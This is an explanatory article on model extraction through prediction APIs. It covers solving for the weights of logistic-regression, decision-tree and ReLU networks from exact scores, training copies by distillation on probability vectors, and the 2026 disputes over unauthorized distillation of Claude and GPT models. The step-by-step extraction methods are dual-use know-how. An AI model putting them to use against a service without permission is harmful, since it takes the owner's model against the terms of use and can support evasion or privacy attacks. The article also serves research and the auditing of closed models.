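# Model extraction through API outputs: probability scores, label-only responses and rate limits

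## What a prediction API returns and what it means to copy a model

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by using its outputs. A company that has trained a model often keeps it on its own servers and gives customers access only through an API (application programming interface), which takes an input from the customer's program and returns an output. Each output carries some information about the model, and someone who collects enough of them can train a second model on them or, in some cases, calculate the first model's internal numbers. How many outputs that takes depends a good deal on how much information the API includes in each one.

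The model behind the API is the target model, and the one an attacker builds from its answers is the copy. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, found that the target is also called the victim, oracle, secret model or mentor, and the copy is also called the substitute, surrogate, knockoff, clone or student.

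### Logits, probabilities and labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Take an image classifier with four classes: cat, dog, fox and rabbit. For every image it computes four raw numbers, one per class, and the class with the largest number wins. These raw numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

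pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add to one. Suppose a photograph produces the logits 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 12.18, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 69.87, so the probabilities are 0.781, 0.174, 0.039 and 0.005. An API can report this result in four ways.

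| Form of answer | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Logits | cat 4.0, dog 2.5, fox 1.0, rabbit −1.0 |
| Full probability vector | cat 0.781, dog 0.174, fox 0.039, rabbit 0.005 |
| Top-k scores, with k = 2 | cat 0.781, dog 0.174 |
| Label only | cat |

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists a fifth form, the winning label with its score, which is equivalent to top-k scores with k = 1.

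The probabilities in the second row keep almost all the information in the logits in the first. Adding the same constant to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't reveal the overall level of the logits. They do reveal the differences between them. The logarithm of 0.781/0.174, for example, is about 1.5, which is 4.0 minus 2.5. Top-2 scores hide how the remaining probability, about 0.04, divides between fox and rabbit. A bare label loses much more information. The label would still be "cat" if the cat logit were 2.51 and the dog logit 2.50. A customer who only wants to sort photographs may not care, but someone copying the model no longer learns how close the photograph lies to the decision boundary, where the winning class changes.

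*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that the prediction APIs of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller machine-learning service BigML all returned high-precision scores along with the label.

A language model does the same arithmetic over a far larger set of classes. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes one logit for each token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer is therefore the result of 300 classifications in a row, and a user who sees only the text sees something close to 300 labels. The match is not exact because many services draw the next token at random according to the probabilities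 instead of always taking the most likely one, so the same prompt can produce different texts. Some APIs also report log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities), usually for a few of the most likely tokens, which makes them another form of top-k scores.

### What the attacker can see and do

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. In the standard threat model for extraction, the attacker chooses inputs, sends them to the API and records the answers, but does not see the target's weights (the numbers set during training) or its training data. Security researchers call this black-box access. Each exchange of an input for an answer is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker can pay for or is allowed to make.

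Within those limits, attackers differ considerably in what they know and how much control they have over the model's input. Jagielski and colleagues separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the particular target. An attacker may know, for example, the target's architecture, or that its owner built it on a model anyone can download. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker supplies the exact numbers that enter the model, from indirect ones, in which the service first converts the input in a way the attacker may not know, for instance by turning English text into a list of word counts.

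The threat model excludes attacks that steal a model without relying on what a remote API returns. For example, an intruder can break into a server and download the weights, and someone holding a device that runs a model can infer the weights by measuring the device's power use.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

How good a copy is depends on what its maker wants it for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims, which differ in how closely the copy must match the target model.

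- **Accuracy** is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. The target's own answers do not enter into it.
- **Fidelity** is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong.
- **Functional equivalence** is agreement on every possible input, including inputs that no ordinary customer would ever send.

A copy's accuracy can differ from its fidelity. Suppose the target is a spam filter that labels 1,000 test messages as spam or not spam and gets 800 right. One copy gets 850 right, but its 150 mistakes are all on messages that the target labeled correctly. The two models agree only on the 650 messages that both get right, so the copy is more accurate than the target (85% compared with 80%) but has a fidelity of only 65%. A second copy gives the target's answer on 980 messages. On the other 20, it corrects ten of the target's mistakes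 and makes ten new ones, so its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity is 98%.

With two classes, the accuracies of the target and the copy limit what fidelity can be on the same test set. If the target's accuracy is a and the copy's is b, and both are above one half, fidelity must lie between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For accuracies of 80% and 85%, the range is 65% to 95%. For two models that are both 99% accurate, it is 98% to 100%, so choosing to aim for accuracy or fidelity makes little difference on ordinary inputs. The two aims conflict when the target makes a fair number of mistakes.

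*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the point with a model whose decision boundary is a straight line that leaves a few points on the wrong side. A copy with a slightly tilted line that misclassifies the same points has high fidelity. A copy that classifies every point correctly has perfect accuracy but lower fidelity, because it disagrees with the original model on the points that model gets wrong.

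A fidelity figure also means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on test data resembling the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the input space, because a copy can agree closely with its target on the first set and much less on the second. Fidelity also depends on what counts as agreement. Jagielski and colleagues compare only the top labels. A stricter test compares the probabilities, since two models can both output "cat" while one gives it a probability of 0.78 and the other 0.40.

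Functional equivalence is the most demanding of the aims, but even it does not require identical weights. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Doubling all the weights leading into such a unit, along with its bias (a constant added to its input), and halving the weights leading out of it does not change the network's outputs. An attacker cannot tell the two versions apart by querying them, and so can at most recover, from outputs alone, one of many networks that behave identically.

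Functional equivalence is also hard to confirm. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard, even with the weights of both, so no known efficient method works in all cases. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) therefore uses a looser definition, in which the outputs of copy and target may differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs in a stated set. Setting ε and δ to zero gives the strict definition.

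*JudgeStealer* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. It separates functionality extraction, which produces a model whose outputs closely match the target's on the same inputs, from the recovery of internal parts such as weights or the architecture. It gives Model Leeching as an example of functionality extraction. In that attack, the attacker sent task-specific prompts to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa-Large, to match the responses on that one task. Such a copy can do well on its task but be useless for everything else the target does.

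### Why anyone would copy a model

The most obvious motive for copying a model is to save money. When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed the market, Google let model owners charge other users a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, and BigML's prices ranged from $0.10 to $5 for the same number. A customer with a working copy no longer has to pay these fees. Copying also saves some of the cost of development, because the target's answers replace labels that people would otherwise write by hand. At Google's minimum price, a million labels would have cost $500. An attacker with this motive wants correct predictions and has no reason to reproduce the target's mistakes.

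Other attackers use the copy to prepare attacks on the original. A spammer who has copied a filter can test thousands of variants of a message without the filter's operator seeing them, then send only the one that gets through. With the copy's weights, the spammer can also calculate which changes to a message will flip the verdict. The method works only if what fools the copy also fools the target, so fidelity matters most here. It also matters most for privacy attacks such as membership inference, in which the attacker tries to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, adds that the holder of a copy can retrain it for harmful purposes, free of the original service's access controls and usage limits.

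Copying a model can also serve legitimate purposes. An auditor who wants to know how a closed credit-scoring model treats applicants can fit a simple, readable model to its outputs and study that instead. The auditor needs fidelity at least as much as the spammer does, since a copy that corrected the target's mistakes would hide what the auditor is investigating. Because the auditor's queries can look just like an attacker's, an API that makes copying harder is likely to make such audits harder too.

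### From learning theory to the disputes of 2026

Before companies sold predictions through APIs, learning theorists had long studied how many membership queries it takes to identify an unknown function. In a membership query, the learner picks any input and receives its correct label. In 2005 Lowd and Meek used this idea in an attack that recovers the weights of a linear two-class model. Cloud companies then began to sell predictions by the query, and in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML. Most of the literature that Oliynyk and colleagues collected dates from that year or later. By 2025 the targets included language models, image generators and components of self-driving cars, according to work cited in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 model extraction became a dispute between companies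 and then between governments, after Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models' abilities on a large scale.

That quarrel is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is one way to extract a model, though an attacker can also do it by calculating the weights directly. Nobody in the dispute objects to the technique itself. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also describes it as a common method, which becomes "adversarial" when someone uses a model's outputs without authorization to build another model with similar capabilities.

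So the dividing line is permission, which the contract defines for most customers. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 gives the customer ownership of the output but, apart from a "Permitted Exception", forbids using it to develop models that compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI's separate *Business Terms* prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks" by name, but they let customers fine-tune models within OpenAI's service and train classifiers on the output, provided the customers do not distribute or sell those classifiers.

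Breaking such a contract is not necessarily illegal. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times report on a Reuters investigation, states that distillation is not illegal. It adds that Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the NSA, CISA and FBI, also calls the technique legitimate in research, but describes the campaigns of six named companies as malicious and in violation of terms of use. Later allegations that OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra was copied rest largely on anonymous sources and statements from the American providers. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*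 reports that these allegations mainly concern possible breaches of service agreements and that no court has established the alleged conduct.

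## Solving for a model's parameters from exact scores

Each exact score that an API returns gives the attacker an equation in which the input and output are known and only the model's weights are unknown. With enough of these equations, the attacker can solve for the weights directly instead of training a copy to imitate the model. School algebra is enough for the simplest models. Neural networks require much more, and the method has so far worked only on small ones.

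### A logistic regression in three queries

Logistic regression is a common model for two-class problems such as spam filtering. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a bias, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of d input numbers, w is the list of d weights, w·x is the sum of their products and b is the bias. Rearranging the formula gives

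ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which anyone can calculate from the returned probability. The right-hand side is linear in the unknowns, which are d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all.

Take a model with two inputs, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three queries.

| Query | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
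|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5002 | b = 0.5002 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.4994 | w₁ + b = 2.4994 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5002 | w₂ + b = −0.5002 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ ≈ 1.999 and w₂ ≈ −1.000, with b ≈ 0.500. The small error arises because the API returns only four decimal places. On (1, 1), an input the attacker has not tried, the copy returns 0.8174 and the target returns 0.8176. The three labels alone (positive, positive, negative) would not have determined the weights, since a model with weights (5, −3) and bias 1 gives the same labels.

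The queries have to be independent. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would not reveal w₂, because the second number is zero in all of them. Random inputs almost always avoid this problem, so the attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in a single batch.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on a logistic regression model for each of their two-class data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the target's label on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, the queries would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

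With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and bias, and softmax combines the results. The logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is still linear in the weights, so in principle d + 1 full probability vectors are enough to reproduce the model's behavior. Tramèr and colleagues instead fitted all the weights numerically. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, they needed 530 queries for complete agreement, though half as many gave 99.96% agreement on test data.

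The same numerical method also works on a network with a hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), but the solver can find weights that reproduce the recorded scores fairly well but aren't the right ones. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns, one query per unknown gave 98.68% agreement on test data, and five per unknown gave 99.96%.

An attacker may not need as many equations as unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknowns using only a tenth as many equations, and obtained a copy whose probabilities were off by about a thousandth. They then used the copy to reconstruct recognizable faces of all 40 people in the training data, with about a twentieth of the queries needed to do so through the API.

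### Amazon and BigML in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two live services. In each of the four attacks below, the copy matched the target on 100% of the inputs tested.

| Service | Target | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
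| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The digits model had 64 inputs and ten classes, so the attack used 650 (10 × 65) queries, one for each unknown. The attack on the income model cost only 15 cents but took more work, because Amazon first sorted each numeric input into ranges, and the attackers had to find the edges of those ranges by changing one input until the score jumped. It helped that Amazon set any omitted inputs to zero, so a query with a single input filled in produced an equation with a single unknown.

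Decision trees need a different approach. A tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a customer's income is above a certain figure, and each result determines the next test until the input reaches a leaf. The leaf holds a label and a confidence value based on the training records that ended up there. Every input that reaches the leaf gets the same value, so there is no smooth formula to invert. But two leaves seldom share both a label and a confidence value given to many decimal places, so the pair can identify the leaf.

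Suppose a loan applicant who lives in the north and has an income of 50 gets the answer "approve, 0.8731". The attacker keeps the region fixed and varies the income. The answer stays the same between 30 and 72 and changes outside that range, so the path to this leaf must include tests at 30 and 72. A binary search can locate these thresholds as precisely as the attacker likes. Each new answer belongs to another leaf, and the attacker repeats the procedure for each one until no new leaves turn up.

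Different leaves can share an identifier, however. The steak-survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct pairs of label and confidence, and the basic procedure produced a copy that agreed with it on just 92.45% of test data. The attackers could do better because BigML accepted incomplete inputs. When a query lacked the value for the next test, the service returned the answer stored at that point in the tree. The attackers could therefore start with a blank query, fill in one value at a time and reconstruct the tree from the top down, which raised agreement to 100%.

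### How slopes reveal a ReLU network

Solving equations by numerical fitting does not guarantee the right weights once a network has hidden layers, but a more exact method works for networks built from ReLU units. Such a unit, or neuron, is on when the total of its weighted inputs and bias is positive, and off otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. The attacker can measure its slope by moving the input a little and dividing the change in the score by the size of the step. The slope changes abruptly where a neuron's total is exactly zero, because the neuron switches there. An input where this happens is called a critical point, and the change in slope comes from that neuron alone.

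A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the calculation:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 4)

At the input (1, 1), the first neuron's total is zero and the score is 6. Raising x₁ to 1.1 gives a score of 6.7, so the slope on that side is 7. Lowering it to 0.9 gives 5.9, a slope of 1, so the slope changes by 6. The same test on x₂ gives slopes of 1 and −2, a change of 3. The second neuron is on throughout, so it adds the same amount to both slopes and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

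The two slope changes, 6 and 3, are the absolute values of the first neuron's input weights, 2 and −1, multiplied by its output weight, 3, so the first input weight is twice the size of the second. To compare their signs, the attacker increases both inputs by the same amount. If the signs matched, the slope would change by 6 + 3 = 9, but it changes by only 3, so they are opposite. The weights are therefore proportional to 2 and −1, and because the neuron's total is zero at (1, 1), its bias must be −1 on the same scale. The scale doesn't matter because the next layer can compensate for it.

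These measurements don't determine on which side of the critical point the neuron is active. A neuron with weights −2 and 1 and a bias of 1 would produce the same change in slope. Jagielski and colleagues resolve this by finding an input at which every hidden neuron's total is zero, then moving one neuron's total up and down. Only the upward move changes the score. In general, such an input exists only if the network has fewer hidden neurons than input dimensions.

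The attacker also has to find the critical points. Jagielski and colleagues draw a straight line through the space of inputs and measure the score's slope at two places on it. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches in between. They calculate where the two linear pieces would meet and query that point. If the score matches the prediction, they have found the critical point. If not, several neurons switch in the interval, so they divide it and try again. Once they have the hidden layer, they solve a system of linear equations to find the output layer.

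Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Copying a network of 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. Copying one of 100,000 parameters took 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the target on two images. Copies of larger networks were less faithful because roughly one slope measurement in 10,000 was wrong, which caused an error in a weight and then in the neuron's bias. The researchers corrected much of this by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and training the biases and the output layer on the target's answers. A copy of a 400,000-parameter network corrected this way reached 99.31% fidelity after about 4.8 million queries.

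### Deeper networks

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* extended the method to several hidden layers by recovering them one at a time. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and then target the second layer.

In a deep network, a critical point may belong to a neuron in any layer. The attacker treats every point as if it came from the layer being recovered. Points that belong to the same neuron in that layer give the same weights, while points from deeper neurons mostly give weights that don't match, which the attacker discards. At any one point, about half the neurons in the preceding layer are off, and the weights on their connections can't be recovered from that point, so the attacker has to assemble each neuron's weights from several critical points.

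Errors are harder to handle because they grow from layer to layer. An error of about one part in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. The attack reduces the error by calculating where a recovered neuron's critical points should be, querying the target to find where they actually are, and correcting the weights to match.

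In 2020 the largest networks recovered this way had 100,480 parameters with one hidden layer, or 4,020 with two. In the general case, finding the neurons' signs took computing time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and applied its techniques to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters. However, *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier work had recovered neurons' weights, the step before finding their signs, only in networks of three layers or fewer. If so, nobody had recovered the whole 1.2-million-parameter network using only its scores.

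*Navigating the Deep* traced the failure in deeper networks to two causes. Some critical points gave too few equations to determine the weights, and points from deeper layers, which become more numerous as networks get deeper, were mistaken for points from the layer under attack. The paper proposed a remedy for each. Other researchers extended the attacks to more kinds of networks, for example those with PReLU units, which multiply negative totals by a learned number instead of replacing them with zero. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) attacked such networks end to end, including some trained on MNIST.

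All of these attacks required the attacker to know how many layers the network had and how many neurons were in each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed that requirement for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. They guess that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and run part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is one too high, the next layer's weights on the nonexistent neuron come out as zero. In one test, the true number was clear because the quantity they monitored fell by about seven orders of magnitude when the guess passed it.

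The table lists some of the larger or deeper networks recovered from scores. Layer widths are ordered from input to output, so 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output.

| Source | Network | Weights or parameters | Queries | Match with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | One hidden layer | 400,000 | 4.8 million | Same label on 99.31% of test images |
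| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | Scores within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | Scores within about 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Shen and colleagues | 784-64-64-10 | 54,912 | 8.4 million | Scores within about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Shen and colleagues' attack on the last of these took 44 minutes on a single server. Attacks on larger networks with many layers have been less successful. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack access to the target's gradients and internal activations, which no ordinary API provides. On their largest synthetic network, it still recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer. It recovered 51 to 57 neurons in that layer when the network used Leaky ReLU instead, presumably because a Leaky ReLU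 neuron still outputs a small fraction of a negative total, while a ReLU neuron outputs zero.

### What stops the method on large models

Deeper networks are harder to extract partly because some neurons hardly ever switch on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found neurons in trained networks that stayed on or off through many queries, and the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth. They studied attacks that use only labels, but attacks that use exact scores also depend on seeing neurons switch. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) tested another label-only attack on networks with up to six hidden layers of 16 neurons.

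Jagielski and colleagues prove that some ReLU networks with only two layers are infeasible to extract, even from exact logits. Such a network can output zero everywhere except inside a small box in the input space, so the attacker learns almost nothing until a query lands in the box. If the box's position depends on k inputs with p possible values each, finding it takes on the order of pᵏ queries, or about 10²⁴ for ten inputs of 256 values each. Networks trained on real data are not designed this way. The proof rules out an extraction method that works on every network, but it does not show that any particular commercial model is safe.

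Limited numeric precision is a more immediate obstacle. The attacks measure a slope by subtracting two nearly equal scores, which works if the target computes and returns 64-bit numbers. Between 1 and 2, neighboring 64-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a change of a millionth is easy to measure. In the common 16-bit format, the gap is about 0.001, so a change of a millionth is lost to rounding. The attacker can take larger steps, but these are likely to cross several critical points at once and mix up their effects. An API that rounds its scores causes much the same problem, whatever precision the model uses internally.

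*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of stealing weights by measuring a device's power use, says the query attacks don't apply to its targets, partly for this reason. Those targets are larger convolutional networks, a kind often used for images, and they calculate in 16 bits. The paper also describes the query attacks as limited to relatively simple networks whose layers get narrower. But Shen and colleagues recovered a 40-50-60-10 network, whose hidden layers get wider, so that limit is less firm.

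The attacker must also be able to send almost any input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* assumes that inputs can be any real numbers, but an ordinary digital image has only 256 brightness levels per color channel, so the smallest possible step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model is more restrictive because it accepts only whole tokens, so the attacker can't change its input by a tiny amount.

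Hiding the architecture offers less protection than it once seemed to, at least for small fully connected networks. Shen and colleagues leave convolutional and more complex architectures to future work. Large language models differ more fundamentally because their attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, use softmax internally and so are not made up of linear pieces. The last layer, however, is linear up to the final softmax, and researchers have recovered information about its weights from log-probabilities.

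## Training a copy on full probability vectors

When a model has too many parameters to solve for, an attacker can train a copy to reproduce its answers. The attacker does not need to know the target's architecture or measure tiny changes in its scores, and the copy can be a different kind of network. The copy is only an approximation, and its quality depends on how much it learns from each query. The method is ordinary distillation, in which the target is called the teacher and the copy the student.

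### The attack step by step

The attacker first chooses inputs, such as web photographs if the target classifies images. The choice may matter less with full vectors than with labels. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026), a study of small training sets, found that their quality mattered little when every example had a fixed soft label.

The attacker sends these inputs to the API and stores each one with the probability vector that comes back. The stored pairs are the copy's training set. For each input, the copy produces its own vector q, and a loss function measures how far q is from the target's vector p. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

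H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = H(p, q) − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the target's vector, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. It doesn't depend on the copy, so minimizing cross-entropy gives the same result as minimizing KL divergence. Suppose the target returns (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and the copy predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The cross-entropy is 0.8545 and the entropy of the target's vector is 0.6843, so the KL divergence is their difference, 0.1702. The KL divergence would be zero if the two vectors matched.

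The attacker averages the loss over the stored pairs and reduces it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, write the attacker's aim as

minimize E₍ₓ from Q₎ [ L(copy(x), target(x)) ]

where L is the loss, E is the average and Q is the distribution the attacker's queries come from. Under this definition, success means matching the target on the attacker's kind of input, which may differ from what ordinary customers send.

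The attacker then measures the copy's fidelity on inputs held back from training. This check is necessary even when the training went well. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that students deviate from their teachers' probabilities despite being trained to match them. If agreement is too low, the attacker sends more queries and trains again. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who use earlier answers to design more informative queries, which reduces the total number needed.

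A company that distills its own model has an easier task than an attacker, who usually has only the target's probability vectors. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the best-known form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They found that the large model's original training data worked well for training the small one, and that adding a second loss term for the correct labels, with a lower weight, improved the results.

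### What one example does to the copy

The gradient of the loss shows how a single example changes the copy. If the copy's logits are zᵢ, the cross-entropy can be rewritten as

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to one logit gives a simple result:

∂H/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

The gradient is the copy's prediction minus the training target. The same formula holds when the target is a label, written as a vector with a one for that class and zeros elsewhere.

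| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's prediction | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target's vector | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient from the vector | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient from the label | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient. Training on the vector raises the logit for class 1, lowers the one for class 3 and barely changes the one for class 2, because the copy's 0.30 is already close to the target's 0.28. With the label, the downward push on class 2 is fifteen times as strong and exceeds the push on class 3, although the target gives class 2 fourteen times as much probability as class 3.

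After subtracting each gradient from the copy's logits once, the copy gives class 2 a probability of 0.27 with the vector and 0.18 with the label. The label brings class 1 closer to the target of 0.70, raising it to 0.68, while the vector raises it only to 0.57. But the vector's gradient is zero once the copy predicts (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), whereas the label's gradient is zero only when class 1 has all the probability. In practice, nearby examples with other labels keep the copy from reaching that extreme, so its final prediction depends on which other inputs the attacker queried.

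### Temperature

An accurate classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class, which makes the rest of the vector hard to learn from. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that a network assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. For another 2, the numbers may be the other way around. The difference is informative, but probabilities this small have almost no effect on the cross-entropy. Their solution was to divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

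pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures make them more even. The photograph in the first section has logits of 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and −1.0, which give the following probabilities.

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.781 | 0.174 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.409 | 0.281 | 0.193 | 0.117 |
| 20 | 0.280 | 0.260 | 0.241 | 0.218 |

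Both models use the same temperature during training, and the copy returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

An attacker who receives only ordinary probabilities can still use this technique. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. With T = 4, the rounded probabilities in the first row become 0.409, 0.281, 0.194 and 0.116, almost exactly the values in the second row. The API must report enough decimal places for this to work, because a probability rounded to zero stays at zero.

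A higher temperature also shrinks the gradient, which becomes (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. The difference between the softened probabilities shrinks by roughly a factor of T as well. Hinton and colleagues therefore multiply this loss by T² when they combine it with a loss for the correct labels, so that changing the temperature does not much change the relative weight of the two.

If T is much larger than the logits, the gradient is approximately

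(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (CT²)

where vᵢ are the target's logits, C is the number of classes and each model's logits average zero. Training then amounts to matching the logits themselves, including those of very unlikely classes. Those logits may contain useful knowledge, but they may also be mostly noise, because the target's own training did little to constrain them. In the MNIST experiments by Hinton and colleagues, the best temperature depended on the size of the small network. With at least 300 units in each of its two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better, which suggests that a very small network does best to ignore the most negative logits.

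A single temperature doesn't suit every input equally well, because it leaves some probability vectors much more concentrated than others. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proposes setting each input's temperature in proportion to its largest logit.

### Bits per answer

The simplest reason to prefer probability vectors is that they can carry more information than labels. A label that picks one of C classes carries at most log₂ C bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes and about 10 bits for a thousand. It carries less if some classes are more common than others or if the attacker could have guessed the answer. A ten-class vector with four decimal places has around 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, so it can carry at most about 101 bits.

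Much of that capacity may go unused. If the target gives 0.9999 to the winning class for almost every image, its vectors contain little more than the label, and the last decimal places may be noise. The capacity figures are therefore an upper limit on the useful information a vector can give the copy.

### Similar classes and a missing digit

Some of the information that a probability vector adds to a label is about which classes resemble each other. Hinton and colleagues point out that a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A label alone doesn't distinguish between these two wrong answers.

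These resemblances also differ from image to image, and those differences seem to matter. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) tried to get the benefit of soft labels by using one average vector for all images in a class instead of a separate vector for each image. This worked no better than plain labels, even though an average vector still records that cats generally look more like dogs than like trucks.

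Hinton and colleagues tested how much a small network can learn from a larger one's probability vectors. The large network had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. They trained it on all 60,000 MNIST training images, using strong regularization (measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely) and small random shifts of the images, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A network with 800 units per layer, trained without regularization, made 146 errors. When they also trained this smaller network to match the large one's vectors at a temperature of 20, it made 74, although its training images were not shifted.

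They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network. The small network made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because its bias for class 3 was far too low. After the researchers raised the bias by 3.5, the network made 109 errors and got 98.6% of the threes right. It had learned to recognize 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to class 3 on images of other digits. If the large network had returned only labels, it would hardly ever have labeled one of these images a 3.

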